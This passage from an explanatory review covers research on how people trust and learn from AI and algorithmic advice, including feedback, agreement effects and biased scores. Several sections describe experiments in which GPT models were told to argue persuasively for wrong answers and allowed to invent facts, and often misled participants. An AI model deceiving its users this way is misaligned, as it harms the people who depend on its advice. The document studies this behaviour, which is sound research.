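Which source people prefer can also depend on the task. Logg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommendation software for books, films and jokes. Participants preferred the algorithm in Logg and colleagues' own song and dating tasks, which may seem just as subjective, possibly because these tasks were about other people's tastes. A woman choosing a film for herself has good reason to think that a friend knows what she likes, but her own taste doesn't determine a song's place in next week's chart.

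Most of these experiments compared the algorithm with ordinary people, but people give more weight to an expert's advice. In a medical study that Logg and colleagues cite, people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Logg and colleagues point out that this is hard to call a bias, because nobody has established how much weight a single doctor's opinion deserves.

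### Paying for algorithmic forecasts

People who expect an algorithm to be accurate may pay too much for its advice. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 311 students at the University of Osaka saw a chart of a year of share prices for each of ten unnamed companies and forecast what the price would be 30 days later. They then stated the most they would pay for advice, which had a random price, before forecasting again.

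The advice came from a machine-learning algorithm, from the average forecast of 198 professional analysts, or from the average forecast of 233 students. Each participant knew about only one of these sources and had no information about its accuracy. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error cost one point. An offer of five points therefore made sense only if the participant expected the advice to bring her forecast about five percentage points closer to the truth.

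| Source of advice | Average offer | Weight on advice after buying | Change in forecast score | Change after paying for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | about 0.8 | +0.07 | −3.08 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | about 0.8 | +0.94 | −2.17 |
| Students | 3.02 | 0.57 | +1.21 | −1.43 |

Participants offered the most for the algorithm's advice, although it helped them least. Hanaki and colleagues had predicted that analysts would attract the highest offers, but the algorithm's lead over analysts was only marginally significant (p = 0.095). The human advice was an average of individual forecasts, and averaging removes much of the error, so this advice was probably better than a single analyst or student could have provided. Participants could not have known which source was best, but they were wrong to expect a large improvement from any of them on a task where even professionals struggle.

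In a second experiment, the 201 participants did not offer more for the algorithm's advice. They made a new offer in each of 20 rounds, using points they had first earned, since people may be careless with money that an experimenter has given them. After every round, they saw the true price, the advice and what they had gained or lost by buying it, or would have if they had relied on it. Offers did not differ significantly between participants who read a detailed description of the source and those who saw only the words "algorithm" or "human expert".

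With the detailed description, first-round offers averaged 3.03 points for the algorithm and 3.75 for the analysts. Participants also moved further towards the analysts' forecasts (0.71–0.77 of the way) than towards the algorithm's (0.59–0.62). They continued to overpay: offers fell by only about 0.8 points over the 20 rounds, and buyers of either kind of advice still lost points on average. Participants offered more for the algorithm's advice after it had improved their forecasts, but gave little weight to whether the improvement had been worth the price. In the last ten rounds, the algorithm's advice no longer measurably improved forecasts, partly because participants had become better at forecasting on their own.

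### Advice in conversation

A chatbot, unlike a number on a screen, can explain its advice, answer questions and respond to what the user wants. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with a human adviser in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat, either with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another participant, while others decided without advice. The researchers told participants truthfully whether they were chatting with an AI or a person, and promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. The final sample of 572 people included those who acted as advisers.

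Participants rated the AI much more highly than the human advisers, giving it 5.64 rather than 4.35 for trustworthiness and 5.82 rather than 4.45 for rationality on seven-point scales. The ratings for these qualities, and for how convincing and how good the advice was, differed by 0.89 to 0.98 standard deviations. That is about twice the difference Logg and colleagues found by changing the label on identical advice, but the two experiments measured different things. Here the advice itself differed. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, gave more facts about the charity, and justified its recommendations more often. The ratings may therefore reflect better or fuller advice rather than a preference for machines. Nobody in the experiment had to choose between the two kinds of adviser.

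Only 64% of the people who chatted with a human believed they had. Their doubts do not seem to explain the main differences in ratings, which remained when Maier and colleagues looked only at participants who believed they were talking to a person.

The higher ratings did not lead to different donations. People donated £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant. The data were about five times as likely if the AI and the person had the same effect as if their effects differed, which is moderate evidence of no difference. The evidence that the AI had no effect compared with no advice is weaker, with a ratio of 2.4, so the AI may have changed donations by a few pounds.

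Part of the explanation may be that the AI and human advisers gave nearly the same advice. When they suggested an amount, the AI's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. When the researchers asked the model directly what it would do, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but in conversation it adapted to the user's views and so did little to change people's decisions. The decision also depended on the participant's values, and someone can find an adviser rational and well informed without wanting to give more.

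This limits the comparison with the earlier experiments, in which advice could bring people closer to a correct answer. The finding that people give a machine more credibility than an ordinary person seems to extend to chatbots, though possibly for a different reason. When Logg and colleagues asked people what an algorithm was, the most common kind of answer (42%) was mathematics or a calculation. Trusting a calculation to predict a chart position doesn't necessarily mean trusting a chatbot's opinion about charity, yet Maier and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot as more rational than a person even on that subject.

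People may not abandon a chatbot after seeing it make mistakes as readily as they abandoned the statistical model. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people a long series of forecasts with the actual outcome beside each one, all from a model that did a single task. Chatbot users often never learn the right answer, and they may learn little about the quality of a chatbot's tax advice from its error about a historical date. Even repeated errors may not stop people from following a chatbot's advice, since students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues often followed an assistant that had been wrong every time.

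## How far trust follows an accuracy record

People can learn how accurate an adviser is by reading a figure or by watching the adviser succeed and fail. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested both in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether someone who had been on a speed date wanted to see the other person again. Participants answered, saw a computer model's prediction, and could then change their answer. Some knew nothing about the model's accuracy, while others had read that it was correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large earlier data set. Each figure was true because the researchers had built four models, one with each accuracy level, that made identical predictions for the forty dates in the experiment.

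Halfway through, participants learned how many of the first twenty dates they had predicted correctly and that the model had got 80% right. The model's stated accuracy affected how often people switched to its answer and how much they said they trusted it, but the effect was smaller after this feedback. In a second experiment, the stated accuracy still mattered after the feedback if the model had got everything right in the first half, but hardly mattered if it had got only 55% right.

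This is roughly how people should weigh a model's stated accuracy against the accuracy they observe. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of 20, so a score of 80% is no reason to reject the stated figure. Its chance of getting 11 or fewer right is below one in 10,000, so after a score of 55%, users should assume that the stated figure does not apply to their cases.

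An exploratory analysis suggested that people also compared the model's score with their own. They generally trusted it more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) later also examined the model's stated confidence in each prediction. Stated confidence raised trust, but less than stated or observed accuracy did, according to a summary in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024).

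Yin and colleagues told participants how many of the model's answers were right. But chatbot users have to keep count themselves, and the chatbot's answers can include arguments that they are correct.

### A record built up in conversation

The four experiments by Jones and colleagues come closer to this situation. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants got about half right. Each then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again.

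In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers gave it an answer to each question, told it to argue for that answer as effectively as possible, and allowed it to make things up. Participants in the conversations knew only that they would talk to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. During the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

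In the first two experiments, each adviser built its record on four questions, two that the participant had confidently got right and two that she had confidently got wrong. Every adviser, however accurate, agreed with her on two and disagreed on two, so a participant who judged advisers only by how often they agreed with her would have seen no difference between the helpful and the unhelpful one.

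In the first experiment, 123 students received outcome feedback after every conversation. On the fifth question, they adopted the helpful adviser's answer 95% of the time, the mixed adviser's 80% and the unhelpful adviser's 61%. The rates for the helpful and unhelpful advisers clearly differed, but the mixed adviser's rate did not differ significantly from either.

Over the first four conversations, the students learned to rely less on the unhelpful adviser. When it disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rate rose in the fifth, where students' average confidence in their first answer was 21 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 91 for the earlier questions.

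Even allowing for chance switching, 61% is high, but whether it was unreasonable depends on what students thought of the adviser at the start. Suppose a student thinks her first answer has a 60% chance of being right, and she began with no idea how accurate the adviser was. After seeing it make four errors out of four, she should expect it to be right about one time in six. If it then disagrees with her, her confidence in her own answer should rise to about 88%, because when there are only two options, the one that a usually wrong adviser rejects is probably right.

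But she may have started with a high opinion of such advisers, equivalent to having seen one get nine answers out of ten right. Adding this adviser's four wrong answers makes that nine out of fourteen, or 64%. When this adviser disagrees with her, her confidence in her own answer should fall to about 45%, so switching is just about reasonable. The students had noticed the errors. On a seven-point scale of how often the adviser was wrong, they gave the unhelpful one 5.6 and the helpful one 3.0. Some may have followed the unhelpful adviser anyway because they had trusted it so much at the start.

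A good record also made bad advice more persuasive. When the helpful adviser argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, it persuaded 96% of students, though this figure comes from only 24 people. Across all three groups, 51% of students answered the fifth question correctly before the conversation and 47% did afterwards.

### What happens without feedback

In the second experiment, 128 students had the same conversations but did not learn the correct answers. On the fifth question, they adopted the helpful adviser's answer 90% of the time, the mixed adviser's 88% and the unhelpful adviser's 89%. Their reliance also did not fall over the earlier conversations.

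The researchers had run these two experiments at different times, so the students might have differed in some other way. The third experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder, because the last question was the one each student had most confidently got right (average confidence 95) and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Half the students saw a one-line hint from "an experimental AI assistant" instead of having a conversation.

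| How students received the advice | Adopted the wrong answer after a helpful record | Adopted the wrong answer after an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students in conversation followed the helpful adviser far more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, they followed the unhelpful adviser slightly more (48% versus 38%), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Because the students were so confident, chance switching should have been only about 3%, but the unhelpful adviser's 21% was not significantly above that.

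All of these figures are overreliance rates, since the advice on the last question was always wrong. The highest rate comes from students who had used feedback sensibly and learned that their adviser was accurate. An accuracy record helps people choose between advisers, but they cannot use it to tell when a usually reliable adviser is about to be wrong.

Feedback also made people rely more on helpful hints than on unhelpful ones, even though the hints included no arguments. People may have learned whether an adviser's answer was a useful clue without forming a relationship with the adviser. The record's effect on switching did not differ significantly between hints and conversations. Its effect on confidence was larger in conversations (37 points) than with hints (18 points), but that difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

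The finding that people did not learn without feedback conflicts with some earlier research. In a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, discussed by Jones and colleagues, people guessed the dates of historical events and came to rely more on better advisers without learning the true dates. Someone who knows roughly when the United States adopted its constitution can tell that an adviser who suggests 1450 is ignorant. A wrong answer to a two-option question is weaker evidence of ignorance, and a fluent chatbot can make it sound plausible.

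Balancing agreements and disagreements also removed a clue that people often have outside the laboratory. The results are good evidence that students did not learn the adviser's accuracy from its arguments, but weaker evidence that people never learn without feedback. In the second experiment, students who received no feedback still seem to have learned something about accuracy. They rated the helpful adviser as wrong less often than the unhelpful one, 3.0 compared with 4.0 out of 7, but relied on both equally.

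### Whether true arguments are more convincing

On the final question of Jones and colleagues' first experiment, the AI persuaded students of false answers 82% of the time and true answers 76% of the time, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had expected false claims to be harder to defend than true ones. If they were, people would need less feedback.

A larger analysis combined the first and last conversations from all four experiments, using only cases where the AI disagreed with the participant. The AI succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 71% when arguing for a falsehood. This gap grew with the participant's initial confidence, from about 1 percentage point at a confidence of 50 to 17 points at 90. Nearly all of the increase came from people whose first answer was right, because they were much harder to persuade when they were more confident. People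 who were confidently wrong were still fairly easy to correct.

Discussion seems to have helped students who received no feedback. Early in the third experiment, they accepted 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones when they could talk to an adviser that disagreed with them. With one-line hints, they were no more likely to accept true answers than false ones. Some false answers were hard for the AI to defend. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. When told to argue that the starter reached half its ten-day size on day five instead of day nine, the AI gave up in 54% of conversations. Without the conversations in which the AI gave up, the overall advantage for true claims fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

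Confidence is an unreliable defence, because 45% of the answers that participants had given with a confidence of at least 90 were wrong. People also tend to consult an AI about things they are unsure of, and Jones and colleagues found that the truth had almost no advantage in those cases. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, though those who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted slightly more.

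Students who rejected a false claim did not trust the adviser less afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. The unhelpful adviser had also supported two answers that the students felt sure of, and they had no way of knowing that those answers were wrong.

### Human advisers and deliberate deception

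In the fourth experiment, 386 American adults took part online. Some played the adviser, the rest received advice from one of them or from GPT-5, and everyone got feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including cases where the adviser had supported their first answer. When adviser and participant disagreed in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and the human advisers persuaded 50%, so most of the AI's advantage existed before either kind of adviser had a record.

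A good record made participants significantly more likely to adopt an AI's answer, but not a human adviser's. On the last question, participants adopted the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had been right on every earlier question, and 55% of the time if it had been right on half of them. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

This does not show that people prefer advice labelled as coming from a machine, because the researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor". Of the participants who talked to the AI, 94% recognised it, but those who talked to a human could not tell what they were talking to. The human advisers also had to defend assigned answers to questions they might not understand. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.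 Participants who later learned that such an adviser had been right may have attributed this to luck.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is "lost rather than gained". The preregistered comparison supports this. People followed the always-right AI's advice 90% of the time in the last conversation, which was not significantly higher than the 83% for all the AI advisers in first conversations. But the AI argued for the truth more often in those first conversations than in the last ones. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers added later, the rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041). A good record may therefore add some trust, although there is little room for improvement when people already follow most of the advice.

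Participants were much worse at working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, students rated the unhelpful adviser almost as likely to have made honest errors (an average of 5.7 out of 7) as to have been instructed to argue for wrong answers (5.9). The distinction matters because an adviser that makes honest mistakes about physics may still be useful on other subjects, but one that is trying to mislead its user could be dangerous on any subject.

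The students had little evidence of deception. An adviser that guesses will get all four two-option questions wrong one time in sixteen, and several of the questions were misleading enough that most people got them wrong. An honest but ignorant adviser could plausibly have had the same record. Knowing that GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when asked normally would have exposed the deception.

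### How far these results extend

The exact switching rates in these experiments probably do not apply to everyday use. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The first two ended with the questions students were least sure of, which raised the rates. But the third found the same effect of feedback on questions they were very sure of. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they had little reason to resist a persuasive adviser.

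The advisers also differed from ordinary chatbots, which are not assigned an answer to defend whether or not it is true, and which often agree with the user. GPT-4.5 is no longer available, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. More capable models may be wrong less often but more convincing when they are wrong. GPT-5 already stuck to its assigned answer more consistently in the fourth experiment, never abandoning it in 702 conversations.

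Five conversations in one sitting are also a short history, since many people use an assistant for months or years. The adult sample in the fourth experiment suggests that learning from feedback is not limited to students. But everyone in that sample received feedback, so only the student experiments show what happens without it.

### Outcome feedback compared with explanations

Many designers have tried to help people judge AI advice by explaining how the system reached it. Ahn and colleagues compared such explanations with outcome feedback in two experiments with 1,511 participants in total. Participants estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date, then revised each estimate after seeing the AI's. Some also saw which facts about couples most affected the AI's estimates in general, while others saw which facts most affected its estimate for that couple. Half of the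 participants learned after each final estimate whether the couple had wanted a second date.

Neither kind of explanation reliably increased how much weight people gave the AI's advice. Feedback did, but it improved their predictions only modestly. An exploratory analysis suggested that one reason was that people who received feedback more often moved past the AI's estimate or away from it. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online publication, a user first estimated 25%, saw the AI's estimate of 50%, and changed her answer to 75%. Her weight of advice is (75 − 25) / (50 − 25), or 2, which means she moved twice the distance between her first estimate and the AI's.

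Participants also tended to turn against the AI after following its advice about a couple when their own first estimate would have been better. The feedback was immediate and accurate, but a single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a probability estimate. Suppose the AI estimates a 70% chance that a couple will want a second date, and the user estimates 55%. If the couple do not want one, the user's estimate was closer, but this should happen three times in ten even if the AI's estimates are exactly right.

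### Whether people read the record neutrally

People can draw different conclusions from the same record depending on whose they think it is. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and asked after each sequence whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences, but one group read that they came from AI models predicting share prices, another that they came from people making the same kind of prediction, and a third that they came from dice rolls. A roll counted as a success if it beat an unknown number that stayed the same for the whole sequence.

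After the fastest and slowest participants were excluded, the remaining 810 expected another success more often after mostly successful sequences than after mostly unsuccessful ones. The difference was 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. People who saw successes bunched near the end were also more likely to expect the dice to fail next, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. This hardly happened with human or AI forecasts.

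Herold and colleagues call the AI "quasi-human" because reactions to its successes fell between those for humans and those for dice. The evidence that people reacted differently to AI and human records is mixed. Participants' average reactions did not differ significantly, but a regression on all 19,440 individual decisions showed a clear difference. The regression accounted for some people being generally more optimistic than others, but not for some reacting more strongly to past success, and that omission can make a small difference look more certain than it is.

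The weak reaction to the dice was a clearer mistake. After six successes in eight rolls, the number to beat was probably low. If every number from one to six was equally likely at the start, the chance of another success was about 70%. Predicting a share price's next move from five days of prices is so difficult that six correct guesses probably owe more to luck than to skill. Participants therefore seem to have drawn the strongest conclusions from the least informative records.

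At the end, participants chose whether an AI or a person would supply one more sequence. About four-fifths of those who had seen dice rolls chose the AI, compared with 47–65% of those who had seen AI forecasts, half of which had failed. Seeing the AI fail may have put some of them off, which would fit Dietvorst and colleagues' work on algorithm aversion. But they may also have wanted a change, since most people who had seen human forecasts chose the AI.

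People's attitudes to AI can also affect how they read its results. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, gave German adults tables showing how an AI and a human alternative had performed. In one table, 348 people were satisfied and 98 dissatisfied with how clerks had handled their parking permits, compared with 202 and 41 for an AI system. The clerks had more satisfied customers, but the AI satisfied a larger share, 83% compared with 78%. Other participants saw the same table with the two rows of numbers swapped. Control groups saw the same numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B".

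The parking study had 1,692 participants. A second study, with 2,464, used similar tables about the safety of self-driving cars and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend. All participants had already answered questions about their attitudes to AI. In the parking study, compared with people who saw neutral labels, participants were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the correct answer when their attitudes strongly favoured it, and more than 20 points less likely when their attitudes strongly opposed it. The pattern was similar for self-driving cars. For reoffending, unwelcome results led to more mistakes, but welcome results did not lead to significantly fewer.

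Both supporters and sceptics of AI made these mistakes, and the results with neutral labels show that the difference was not caused by one group being worse at arithmetic. Hemesath and Tepe's conclusion that the cause was motivated reasoning is less certain. Only 52% of participants in the parking study chose the correct answer, barely better than guessing, so many probably didn't work out the percentages. Someone unsure what a table shows may choose the option she expects to be better, whether or not she wants it to be.

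The attitude questions covered both beliefs, such as whether AI makes many errors, and feelings, such as excitement or discomfort, so they cannot separate these explanations. Views on stricter government regulation of AI, which are less directly about its accuracy, had a clear effect only on the reoffending question. Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge that participants may have treated the table as one piece of evidence to weigh against their existing beliefs. That could be a reasonable way to decide which system is better, but it does not justify misreading the table. Printing the percentages would have spared participants the arithmetic, but the studies did not test whether it would have removed the bias.

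### Feedback that people can learn from

The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments had unusually good conditions for learning. They found out the right answer within minutes, could be sure of it, and could compare it directly with the adviser's argument. Some everyday uses of AI are similar. A person who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula can often see immediately whether it works.

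Some feedback is hard to connect to the advice. Someone who follows an assistant's suggestions for a job application and is rejected does not know whether the suggestions were bad or another candidate was better. An applicant who is hired may give the assistant undeserved credit. On some historical, political and personal questions, nobody ever finds out which answer was right.

People don't always use feedback well, even when it is prompt and clear. In a study by Hanaki and colleagues, participants kept overpaying for share-price forecasts despite getting feedback after every round. They had to separate the value of the advice from the ordinary unpredictability of share prices, which is harder than noticing that an adviser chose the wrong one of two answers.

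Jones and colleagues did not test the range of cases between authoritative feedback and none. A user may check an answer with a colleague, a website or another chatbot, any of which could be wrong. If the second source contradicts the first, she has to decide how far to trust each, and if they agree, they may have made the same mistake.

The woman with the pension forecast cannot wait thirty years to find out whether her assistant is accurate. She could ask it to predict her spending next month and compare its prediction with her bank statement. A year of good predictions would be a reason to trust its monthly budgets. But her savings also depend on investment returns, inflation and how long she lives, and she can't tell from her bank statements how well it forecasts those over three decades.

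## Advice that matches what the user already believes

When people do not know how accurate an adviser has been, its agreement with their own well-founded answers can be reasonable evidence that it is reliable. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) tested whether people judge an AI system this way. They used the same speed-dating task as Yin and colleagues.

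### Agreement in place of an accuracy record

In the first experiment, 301 people made 30 predictions with advice from a computer model and never learned which predictions were right. For the first 20, Lu and Yin chose dates that an earlier group had judged confidently, with at least 80% giving the same answer. That answer was right for 14 of the 20 dates.

Each participant saw one of three models. The first gave the popular answer for all 20 dates, the second for 14 and the third for eight. To make the second and third models, Lu and Yin changed as many correct popular answers as wrong ones, so all three models were right about 14 dates. On average, the models agreed with participants' first answers 90%, 67% and 45% of the time, respectively.

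The three models made identical predictions for the last ten dates, which people tended to be unsure about. Participants who had seen the most agreeable model switched to its answer more often than those who had seen the least agreeable one, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.004). Agreement increased reliance whether the model was right or wrong. Participants also thought the agreeable model was more accurate, competent and reliable.

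Their inference was reasonable, given how confident they were. Suppose a participant believes that 90% of her confident answers are right and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to hers. If it agrees with her 90% of the time, she should conclude that it is almost always right. If it agrees 67% of the time, she should put its accuracy at about 72%, and if it agrees 45% of the time, at about 43%. But all three models were right 70% of the time. She would be wrong because she overestimated her own accuracy, and because the model that agreed with her most made the same mistakes as most people. Someone who knew she was right only 70% of the time would find 90% agreement suspicious, since even a perfect model would agree with her only 70% of the time.

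The effect of agreement largely disappeared once people knew the model's accuracy. In the second experiment, 466 new participants learned after the first 20 dates that the model had been right about either 50% or 80% of them. Lu and Yin again varied how often the model had given the popular answer. Participants relied more on the model when its accuracy was higher, by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, but agreement had no significant overall effect.

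Among people who knew that the model had been 80% accurate, those it had often contradicted relied on it slightly more, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). Lu and Yin suggest that these people had begun to doubt themselves. Such doubt would be reasonable, because if a model is right 80% of the time and agrees with someone only half the time, and their mistakes are independent, that person is probably right only half the time and should defer to it. If it agrees with them 80% of the time, they are probably nearly always right and need it less. Participants still rated the agreeable version of the 80% model as more competent and reliable, so their ratings again differed from their behaviour.

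A third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, varied how sure participants were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. When most of the agreements were on answers they felt sure of, participants relied on the model less if it also contradicted answers they felt sure of than if it contradicted only their guesses. This fits Bayes's rule, because contradicting a guess is little evidence that the model is wrong. But when most of the agreements were on guesses, how sure participants were of the contradicted answers had no significant effect on their reliance. Lu and Yin had not predicted this, and it is hard to justify, since contradicting a confident answer should count against the model in either case.

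The third experiment is weaker evidence than the first two. The groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin analysed only the 308 participants who had agreed with it on at most eight of the 12 opening questions. Excluding people based on their answers partly undoes the benefit of random assignment.

### Learning about advisers without feedback

Each participant in Lu and Yin's experiments worked with only one model. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) gave each person several advisers and many chances to learn how they differed. The advisers were computer-controlled but appeared as photographs of people with recorded voices, so the results may not apply fully to AI. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, said which contained more dots and how sure they were, heard one adviser's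 answer, and answered again. The program adjusted the difficulty so that participants were right about 70% of the time.

The first experiment had 46 participants, who each met four advisers 100 times. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. The accurate advisers influenced participants more in both groups. Participants without feedback also rated the accurate advisers higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). Feedback made no significant difference overall, though with 23 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

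By contrast, the students without feedback in Jones and colleagues' second experiment relied equally on good and bad advisers, perhaps because every adviser agreed with them equally often. In Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment, more accurate advisers naturally agreed with participants more often. If a participant is right 70% of the time and her mistakes are independent of the adviser's, an adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with her on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. The difference is small, but participants had hundreds of rounds to notice it.

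In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung separated advisers' accuracy from how often they agreed with the participant. The program chose each adviser's answer according to whether the participant's first answer was right, so an inaccurate adviser could agree often by repeating the participant's mistakes, and an accurate one could agree less often by correcting them. The last two columns of this table follow from the design if the participant's first answer is right 70% of the time.

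| Adviser | Right overall | Agrees with participant | Right when it agrees | Right when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees often | 80% | 80% | 81% | 75% |
| Accurate, agrees less often | 80% | 60% | 92% | 63% |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 60% | 80% | 69% | 25% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less often | 60% | 60% | 75% | 38% |

Without feedback, participants rated the advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Agreement also had a larger effect than accuracy on how far the advice moved their answers, though accurate advisers had slightly more influence than inaccurate ones (p = 0.05). Participants could not have known that some advisers were making the same mistakes they were, so they had reason to trust the ones who agreed.

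That excuse is weaker when participants receive feedback. Accuracy had the largest effect on their ratings, but they still rated the agreeable advisers more highly and followed them more. At each level of accuracy, the less agreeable adviser was more likely to be right when it agreed with the participant. When the advisers disagreed with the participant, the agreeable pair and the less agreeable pair were each right half the time on average. Someone who had learned all this from the feedback would have had no reason to be more influenced by the agreeable advisers. But Pescetelli and Yeung's 23 participants who received feedback may not have learned it all, and some may have kept using agreement as a clue to accuracy.

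The third experiment compared three advisers who were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall. One agreed more when the participant was confident, another agreed more when the participant was unsure, and the third agreed equally often in both cases. Among the 48 people analysed, those without feedback rated the adviser who agreed more with their confident answers highest. Those with feedback rated that adviser lowest and preferred the one who agreed more when they were unsure. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that such an adviser is more useful because its answers overlap less with what the participant already knows.

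These results suggest that people without feedback use their own confidence as a substitute. If so, they should have given the lowest rating to the adviser who mostly supported their uncertain answers, but they gave it to the adviser whose agreement did not depend on their confidence. The preference for the adviser who supported confident answers was also clear only in comparison with this lowest-rated adviser (p = 0.005, one-sided test).

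Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated groups of people who judge one another by whether they agree. When everyone's mistakes were independent, members came to trust the more accurate members more, even without feedback. When some members shared a bias and nobody received feedback, those members came to trust one another and to distrust people with a different bias. Each member was still judging reasonably, given the evidence available.

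### Stereotypes and algorithmic scores

The beliefs in these experiments were about dots and dates. When beliefs are about groups of people, following advice that fits them can harm someone else. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) proposed that decision-makers follow algorithmic advice mainly when it matches their stereotypes or other prior beliefs, which they called selective adherence. According to *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants did not follow the algorithm by default, but they were significantly more likely to follow its negative assessment of someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

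A person who believes the stereotype might say that she was only using what she knew, in line with Bayes's rule. That would be true only if the stereotype were accurate and added something to the information she already had about the individual. Few people have checked either condition. Many would also object to judging someone by ethnicity even if it improved predictions.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested selective adherence in a hiring task with 260 German-speaking participants, most of whom had no experience in human resources. For each of two jobs, participants saw eight applicants, each with a photograph, a short career history and a score that supposedly came from an algorithm, which they could change with a slider. Half the participants saw scores that reflected only qualifications and experience. For the other half, the researchers took about ten points off the scores of applicants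 with Turkish names, so they scored lower than equally qualified Germans.

People who saw the biased scores changed them about a quarter more than people who saw the fair ones. On average, they lowered the German applicants' scores and raised the Turkish applicants'. But only 54 of the 130 people in this group said afterwards that the algorithm had favoured Germans. Some may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing the pattern.

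If selective adherence occurs, people with more negative attitudes to Turkish people should have corrected the scores less. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach correlated three measures of attitude with the amount of correction for each of the two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was significant (r = −0.156, p = 0.012), and they interpret it as showing that people with more positive feelings towards Turkish people corrected more.

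That is weak support. If none of the attitudes mattered and the six tests were independent, at least one of them would still have about a one in four chance of reaching p < 0.05. The reported p-value also implies that the correlation covered all 260 participants, half of whom had seen no bias to accept or correct. The measure counted every change to any applicant's score, in either direction, so someone who lowered a Turkish applicant's score further would have appeared to resist the bias. And since the correlation is negative, the paper's interpretation requires high scores on the attitude scale to mean fewer positive feelings, which is plausible because the scale's answers ran from "very often" to "never".

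Negative feelings were also weakly associated with failing to report the bias (r = 0.183, p = 0.003) and explained about 5% of the variation. This fits the idea that people overlook a bias they share. But the figure again includes people who had seen fair scores and were right to report no bias. A better test would include only people who saw biased scores and measure how much of the ten-point penalty each removed.

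### Advice that confirms or contradicts a diagnosis

In an experiment reported in *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), mental-health professionals and students read about a patient, made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI triage system. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis.

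Judging the system by their own diagnoses was reasonable for the professionals if those diagnoses were usually correct. The students had less reason to do so. Higher acceptance of matching advice is also unsurprising, because people accept it simply by keeping their first answer. It would be stronger evidence of bias if people trusted matching advice more than their own diagnostic accuracy justified.

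Röthlingshöfer and colleagues gave 81 people without medical training eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then received a recommendation from a supposed AI symptom checker and answered again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that four confirmed the participant's diagnosis and four contradicted it.

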